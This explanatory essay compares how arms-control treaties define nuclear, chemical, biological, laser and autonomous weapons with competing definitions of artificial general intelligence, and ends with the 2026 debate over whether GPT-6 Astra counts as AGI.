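Even an agreed limit of zero is hard to verify, because monitors can miss a very small explosion and a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that imitated a muffled test with ordinary explosives. The experiment was meant to improve detection of secret nuclear tests, which US officials accuse China of conducting and China denies.

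According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the treaty had 179 parties by September 2026 but was still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. States have nevertheless set off fewer than a dozen nuclear test explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Several states stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature, so it can't account for the whole decline.

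Weapons law does set some numerical limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The limit was exact, but the two governments lacked a procedure they both trusted for measuring yields. For years American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, while seismologists argued about how to convert the size of a tremor into a yield. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on ways to measure explosions at the test site.

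### What counts as a nuclear weapon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, doesn't define "nuclear weapon", but it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded "a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. This wording works because two bombs had destroyed cities and governments had tested hundreds more, so people already knew what sort of device the treaty meant.

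The 1967 *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (the Treaty of Tlatelolco) defines a nuclear weapon in Article 5 as any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that also has characteristics suited to warlike use. A missile that carries the device does not count as part of the weapon if the two can be separated.

The phrase about warlike use led to a dispute. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and Argentina and Brazil maintained that the treaty allowed such explosions, even though the same devices could be used as weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this dispute by also covering "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their intended use, which made it harder to evade even though it did not define a nuclear weapon. The nuclear powers still found a shared vocabulary useful, and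 published the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

### Definition by purpose

A nuclear bomb needs one of a few materials, but chemists can invent new poisons faster than diplomats can list them, so the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the Convention permits, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack or law enforcement, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

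Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and whether it counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. The chlorine a waterworks keeps to disinfect drinking water is not a chemical weapon, but the cylinders of chlorine that helicopters dropped on Syrian towns during the civil war were.

These lists, which the Convention calls schedules, determine what governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit, not what counts as a chemical weapon. A chemical that is on none of the three schedules can still be a weapon. Schedule 1 names chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

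This mattered in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, when attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter by smearing a Novichok nerve agent on a door handle. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks in secret, and the schedules did not include them. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon because it was toxic and was not used for a permitted purpose. A ban limited to listed chemicals would not have covered the attack. Member states agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

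The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and it covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". This text was written a year before Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer first copied spliced genes in bacteria. In 2002 researchers in New York assembled a working poliovirus from chemically made DNA, which nobody could have done in 1972. The Convention already covered a virus made that way, since a laboratory that produced one without a peaceful reason would be in breach just as if it had taken the virus from a patient.

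Both conventions can cover agents that nobody has made yet because they define weapons by the relation between a substance, its amount and the reason for having it. The drawback is that somebody has to establish the reason, though quantity can help. A few grams of nerve agent may be enough for a laboratory that tests gas masks, but several tonnes would be hard to explain. Quantity is less revealing for bacteria because a small sample can multiply within days, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for other evidence. The Soviet Union helped to draft that convention but then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

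It can also be unclear whether a use falls under a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Member states argued about such chemicals until 2021, when a majority voted that spraying them as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement.

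### Weapons of mass destruction, 1948

Governments have also tried to cover future weapons explicitly. In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to separate its work from the parallel talks on atomic energy, so it defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to these.

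The last clause defines future weapons by comparison with existing ones. This has the advantage of not specifying how a future weapon must work, but the existing weapons differ greatly in how many people they can kill. A single gas shell might kill a few dozen soldiers, while an atomic bomb can kill most of the people in a city centre. A new weapon with an effect between these two could be comparable to one and not the other, and the Commission gave nobody the authority to decide whether such a weapon met the definition.

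In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning all new types of weapons of mass destruction. Western governments objected that they could neither define nor verify a ban on unidentified weapons, and preferred to negotiate about each type once it was identified. Diplomats in Geneva discussed the proposal for decades without producing a general treaty.

The 1948 wording has lasted mostly because it imposes no duties. Legislators have changed the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" where the term carries a penalty. US federal criminal law, for example, applies it to ordinary bombs and grenades, and in 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction that he and his brother had made from a pressure cooker.

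### Missile defence and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that a country with effective defences might be tempted to strike first. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and added "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

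The negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day replace interceptors. In Agreed Statement D, they provided that the two sides would discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". The statement did not explicitly say whether either side could test such systems in the meantime.

That question became urgent after President Reagan announced a programme of space-based defences in 1983. In October 1985 his administration adopted a new reading, which Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out. On this "broad" interpretation, "ABM system" in the treaty meant only the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972, so Article V did not cover space lasers. Only Agreed Statement D did, and it restricted their deployment but not their development or testing. Sofaer argued that Statement D would be redundant if Article II already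 covered new technology.

Defenders of the "narrow" interpretation started from the word "currently". They read the list as an illustration of what ABM systems contained in 1972, and held that the treaty defined an ABM system by its function of countering strategic missiles. Any system with that function fell under Article V, so developing or testing a space laser was illegal. On this view Agreed Statement D wasn't redundant, because it dealt with exotic systems at fixed sites on land, which the treaty allowed the parties to develop and test but not to deploy without further agreement. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading.

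The narrow reading fits the text better, since "currently" has no obvious purpose if the list was meant to be permanent. But the dispute was settled politically. The administration called the broad interpretation justified but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one, Congress withheld money for tests that would go beyond it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002. The functional definition withstood the broad reading for as long as Congress was willing to defend it, although the list beside it had given lawyers a basis for that reading.

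### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

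The protocol comes close to an operational definition of permanent blindness. It defines the term as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, and serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart with both eyes open. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read letters that most people can read from 200. Any optician can do the eye test, but if a weapon has never been fired, officials must infer from its design what it would do to eyes.

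States agreed quickly by the standards of arms control, for several reasons. The weapons were new but already being developed. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at long range, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that posed a similar risk, until the Pentagon cancelled it the same month. Deliberate blinding horrified the public and offered armies little they could not achieve in other ways. The protocol still allowed most military lasers, including range-finders, target designators and lasers that disable cameras, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

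The ban has held, and no army is known to have fielded such weapons for use in war. But the ban is narrow. It does not forbid building the weapons or cover "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. An army could also claim that its laser was meant to be used against cameras, and an investigator would then have to examine the laser's power, aiming system and training manual to work out what the designers intended.

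### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats hoped to repeat this success with weapons that choose their own targets. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the same Convention since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since about 1990, is a useful test case. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes.

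| Who | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Harpy covered? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Yes |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021 | It selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Yes, along with many landmines |
| British military doctrine, 2011 | It can understand higher-level intent and direction | No |
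| China, 2018 | It is lethal, escapes human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond what people expect | No |

A state that accepts the British or Chinese description can support a total ban without giving up any existing weapons. The American description covers weapons that many armies already own, and the United States combined it with rules for approving them rather than a ban. A seemingly technical choice of wording therefore determines which states would have to give up weapons under a ban. The blinding-laser protocol mostly avoided this problem because few armies had such lasers to give up.

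The word "intervention" is also difficult. Suppose a ship's defensive gun identifies an incoming missile and gives a sailor two seconds to veto the shot. The sailor could intervene, but seldom has time to find out whether they should. A definition based on the absence of intervention would put this gun in a different category from one that allows no veto, although the two would nearly always shoot at the same things.

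Decisions under the Convention require consensus, so any of its more than 120 parties can block a text. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to work out the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group's working text of May 2025 resembles the American wording, describing a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user's intervention in those tasks. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York, where a single state cannot veto the result. As of early October 2026, there was still no treaty.

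Many governments have turned from defining the weapon to specifying the control that people must keep over it, such as limits on where it operates, for how long and against what targets. They can then describe the weapon broadly, even if the description covers many that armies already have, and prohibit only those that nobody can use lawfully. This is closer to the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits chlorine for purposes such as water treatment.

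### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A regulator could borrow several of these techniques for AI, but each depends on some feature of weapons that AI systems may lack.

Nuclear safeguards depend on the fact that a nuclear explosion physically requires a scarce material. Even a bomb designer who knows everything about implosion cannot make a weapon without a few kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can monitor the material and largely ignore what the designer knows. AI has no known counterpart to critical mass, and the computation developers need for a given ability tends to fall as their methods improve.

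The general purpose criterion looks more promising, since most AI has peaceful uses. It works for chlorine because each cylinder is in one place and serves one purpose at a time. But a single AI model can help a student with chemistry homework and a terrorist with a nerve agent at the same time, and its developers may intend neither use. A company might also train a system for peaceful purposes and find that it cannot control the result. Good had this worry about ultraintelligent machines, and a test based on the makers' purpose would have allowed such machines if they were built for peaceful ends.

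The second half of the criterion, about quantities, fails for AI because copying a model takes almost no effort. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, accountants can discover the loss by comparing records with measurements, but copying the file that contains a trained model leaves the original in place. Grams of nerve agent might suggest innocent research and tonnes an arsenal, but the number of copies of a model does not indicate its purpose. Biological agents are the closest to AI in this respect, and the record of the Biological Weapons Convention is not encouraging.

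The Non-Proliferation Treaty could leave its central term undefined because nuclear weapons were already familiar. The 1948 resolution used the atomic bomb as a standard for later weapons, and the negotiators of 1995 had prototype lasers to examine. There is no agreed example of an AI system able to overpower humanity. The debate over autonomous weapons suggests that even real examples might not settle the definition once powerful states or companies own them, because the owners will have reasons to prefer a definition that excludes their own systems.

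The best reply to these doubts is that advanced AI does need a scarce physical input, chips. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Firms in the United States and allied countries design most of the best chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Doing the same work on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count. A copied model also needs chips to run, so controlling them could limit how many copies a thief can run.

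This answers part of the objection about materials, and it gives regulators something to inspect. But a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Inspectors can weigh and seal enriched uranium, but the trained model that chips produce is a file that can be sent out of the building over a cable. The same chips can also be used to forecast the weather or design medicines, so counting them gives at most an upper limit on what their owner can train with present methods.

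## Defining advanced AI by comparison with humans

An inspector who counts a company's chips learns how much computation it can do, but not how capable its models are. People who want to define capability itself usually compare AI with humans, the only known example of general intelligence. But "as good as a human" leaves out most of what someone would need to know to judge whether a system meets the definition.

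Anyone who defines advanced AI by comparison with humans has to specify which humans, which tasks, what share of those tasks, and under what conditions. For example, even a bad Finnish-to-English translation program does better than most people, because most people can't read Finnish, but worse than a professional translator. It may translate weather reports well and poems badly. It may also beat the professional if both have ten seconds a page, but not if the professional has a week and a dictionary. Aguilera Briones finds the questions of which humans, which tasks, and what conditions implicit in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks".

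In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that there is any "human level" to compare with. People differ enormously at any given task, and a machine may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. He instead uses a series of grades. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks as well as an average person, and "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks as well as an expert. "Full" AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts. No human could meet that standard, though a large group of experts might. One person may therefore use "human-level" to mean the ability of an average person, while another means the combined ability of many experts.

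### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Many people have since used this forecast as a pass mark.

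The conditions of the game greatly affect the result. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games of this kind with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. Judges picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular sort of person, but only 36 per cent of the time without those instructions.

Most people, with good reason, did not conclude that GPT-4.5 was AGI. The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in a short conversation, which it might do without being able to plan a week's work. A machine can also lose by exceeding human abilities. Turing noticed that doing arithmetic too well would give it away, and suggested that it would have to make mistakes on purpose.

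### Definitions without a human standard

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without humans altogether. After collecting some seventy definitions of intelligence, they condensed them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. An environment μ might be a game of noughts and crosses or a model of the stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and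 one that needs 20 bits has about a millionth. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

Nobody can compute this score, because finding K(μ) would require checking whether any shorter program also simulates the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones will stop. Researchers have approximated the score by testing agents on randomly generated short programs.

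The formula also requires an arbitrary choice of programming language, even though it avoids the choice of which humans to use for comparison. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, however simple, some language gives it almost the highest possible score.

François Chollet, another AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A person who plays decent chess after a hundred games has shown an ability to learn efficiently that a program trained on ten million games has not. Chollet's test,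 ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids that draw only on basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes. Ordinary people can solve them without practice, so human performance is again the standard.

Aguilera Briones notes the objection that ARC may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. ARC's defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something people have. This reply works well for systems that fail, but it gives less reason to call a system generally intelligent once it passes, because it may still lack something the puzzles don't require.

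### Superintelligence and levels of AGI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is slightly looser than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which had to surpass everyone at everything, so a machine that wrote poor poetry could still be superintelligent. Bostrom also counts a large number of lesser minds working together, which settles the case of the ten thousand copies that Good's definition left open. But he gives no figure for "greatly", and people could argue about which domains are of interest.

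*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis ranks performance. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classes ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman narrow AI.

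Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with people who have the relevant skill, so the Finnish translation program would be compared with people who know Finnish. They assign a general system the level it reaches on most tasks, and consider its autonomy, meaning how far people let it act alone, separately. They described what a suitable set of tests would need to include, but did not build one. A percentile is also hard to establish for tasks on which nobody has measured how skilled adults perform, such as running a small charity or comforting a bereaved friend.

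### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a usable test. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure these abilities, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

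The definition divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is AGI. Each ability has narrower parts with sample tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and speed includes drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
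|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, yet it would forget each day's work by the next morning. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a different set of ten measures, including autonomy and economic output, and multiplies them instead of adding them, so a zero on any one makes the whole index zero. Combining the scores in the table this way would give both GPT-4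 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding all the progress between them.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, and that a college degree is not enough. Many graduates have forgotten calculus or cannot keep a beat, so they would presumably not meet this standard for AGI.

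Another dispute is whether a model should be judged with the help of tools and other workarounds. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by putting a lot of text in front of it at once, and they reduce its factual errors by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide real weaknesses, because they become expensive and unreliable on work that lasts for weeks. Someone interested only in results might reply that people also use notebooks and libraries. This disagreement could remain even if both sides accepted the same test results.

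The theory's success with humans may not carry over to machines. Psychologists group abilities together because they vary together among people, but the same abilities may not go together in a language model. Aguilera Briones makes this point about the tests, whose scores may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, which is again the problem of construct validity. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already considered the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a guide to testing AI, and warned that testers who measure broad abilities no longer have clearly defined tasks.

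### Economic definitions

Another approach defines advanced AI by the work it can do. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that deciding what counts as economically valuable involves a value judgement. For example, childcare counts when a nursery provides it, but may not count when parents look after their own children, because no employer pays for it.

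The charter also doesn't specify a date, and the meaning of "most economically valuable work" changes every time machines take over a kind of work. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and modern farm machines outperform humans at most of that work. People don't call these machines AGI, partly because they usually need a driver, but also because people have moved on to other jobs. Some forecasters avoid this change in meaning by fixing the list of jobs at those that existed in 2025.

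In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effects rather than on a comparison with humans, so several narrow systems could meet it together without any of them being generally intelligent. The drawback is that people may not know for certain whether AI has met the definition until long after the change.

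Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has suggested an earlier sign: a rise in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push these rates up. Halperin estimates that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but they remain far below the level that explosive economic growth would imply. Roytburg also describes research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average around major model releases. Anyone can look up these rates, but they reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

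The most literal economic definition came from a contract in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Keep the Future Human gives the figure as revenue, which would be much easier to reach because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. An accountant could apply either version, but both measure business success rather than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a generally intelligent system would fail the test if its makers gave it away.

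In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but the announcement gave no criterion for the panel to use. By September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, citing The New Stack, reports that Brockman instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

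The main definitions settle the four choices differently:

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | What share | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game, with his forecast as the pass mark | An average judge and a human rival | Typed conversation | Judges wrong at least 30 per cent of the time | Five minutes |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general | Domains of interest | Virtually all, by a wide margin | Not stated |
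| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult with the skill | Non-physical tasks | Most | No agreed tests |
| AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | All | Graders choose the best tests available |
| OpenAI's charter | Human workers | Economically valuable work | Most | The system works autonomously |

### How wording moves forecasts

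Such choices greatly affected forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). The median year for an even chance was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

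The 69-year gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the machines. But the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. A likelier explanation is that respondents thought of a list of puzzles when they read "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

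The form of a question affects the answer even when the definition stays the same. A survey can name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for a year, and Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects of this sort can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Estimates also change with events. In the previous year's survey, the median was 2060 for machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation.

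More recent forecasts use other criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the criterion is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among the institute's experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. In late July 2026, the estimates on the forecasting website Metaculus were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI.

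These groups contain different people, so wording alone doesn't explain the differences between them. Sarma and colleagues find that people often disagree widely even when they use the same definition, have similar training and look at the same data. But reading "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2050" as rival answers to one question would be a mistake.

### The Metaculus tests

Metaculus needs rules that a referee can apply, so it replaces general intelligence with named tests. For the weakly general system, a single program has to do all of the following:

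- hold typed conversations well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game
- score at least 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

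These were sensible choices in 2020, when no single program could do all four, but they work poorly now. The Loebner Prize has not been held since 2019, so a referee has to guess how its judges would have ruled. The limit on SAT papers was meant to prevent memorisation, but developers now train models on much of the public web, which contains many practice papers. A model that is excellent at mathematics could therefore be disqualified because of its training data. Companies also have little reason to spend money on making their best models play an old video game. The question could stay open for years because nobody has run the tests in the required form.

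The general system must pass harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with a suspicious judge and the assembly of a model Ferrari. It must also score at least 75 per cent in every subject of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. A system that understood virology perfectly might fail that section because of errors in the answer key.

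Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep their definition from becoming outdated by specifying tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. Their definition should last longer, but different graders may give the same system different total scores. Metaculus's rules are easier to apply but are becoming less relevant to what people want to know.

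### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as the most intelligent model in the world, which compares it with other models rather than with people. Brockman went further, telling reporters "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web (2026). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he saw an AI using a computer as a possible start of this era. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as later writing that the era was beginning whether people dated it from this model, the last one or the next one. His claim is therefore hard to test against any one of these models.

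Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, but he did not define it. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he had earlier called the term effectively meaningless. Nvidia had not trained the model, but it sold the chips used to train it. It had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web (2026) points out. These interests are a reason to ask what test Huang had in mind, though they don't make him wrong.

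Huang accepted a test for AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved by that definition, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). Astra is not yet AGI by this test. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, has built such a company.

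OpenAI's charter gives no clearer support. Axios describes demonstrations in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a three-dimensional game, and reports OpenAI's claims that it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These tasks are varied and valuable, but they don't represent the whole economy, in which much paid work is physical. Brockman relied on a looser OpenAI definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The Next Web attributes this wording to the charter, but the charter sets the more demanding economic test.

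Memory is the obstacle to counting Astra as AGI under the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues. The advisory firm Forrester observed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra learned as it played the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but that this learning disappeared at the end of each run. If Astra generally fails to store what it learns, it cannot score more than 90 out of 100, and so is not AGI however well it does on the other nine abilities.

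Forrester nevertheless called Astra AGI, using criteria it had published in August 2025. The criteria are learning, collaboration and building software tools. Forrester judged that Astra was just over the threshold for two of the three, and that collaboration was its weak point. Publishing criteria first is better practice than declaring that a system is AGI without defining the term, because critics could have objected to the criteria a year in advance. But a system only has to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision to reach Forrester's first stage, "competent" AGI, and many people would not call such a system general.

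Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. He offered a list of ten tasks and said that Astra could manage one or two of them. A comment by Marcus quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* shows that the list comes from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. It therefore predates the "well-educated adult" definition, which Marcus co-wrote and which appeared in October 2025, although Roytburg presents the list as a way of making that definition concrete. One of the tasks is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly any well-educated adults could do. Forrester makes the fair point that parts of the list look more like superintelligence than AGI.

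Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all" human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but the charter says "most", so such a failure would not refute a claim based on the charter. Halperin also denied that AGI had arrived. He described spending three hours supervising a model as it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that was GPT-5.6, an older model.

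### Whether AGI is a useful milestone

No definition is clearly the best, which makes the argument over Astra harder to settle. Aguilera Briones scored five families of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether they can be tested, require breadth, are explicit about autonomy, specify the standard of comparison, and stay stable over time. Definitions based on intelligence tests, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and on learning new skills, like Chollet's, did best, with three high scores each. Economic definitions scored partial on all five criteria. Definitions that only require a machine to outperform humans on some set of tasks did worst, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

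No family scored high on stability. For example, a harder second version of Chollet's test replaced the first, so results from the two can't be compared directly. Aguilera Briones chose the criteria to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived, and accepts that someone who wanted an early warning of danger would weigh them differently and tolerate more false alarms.

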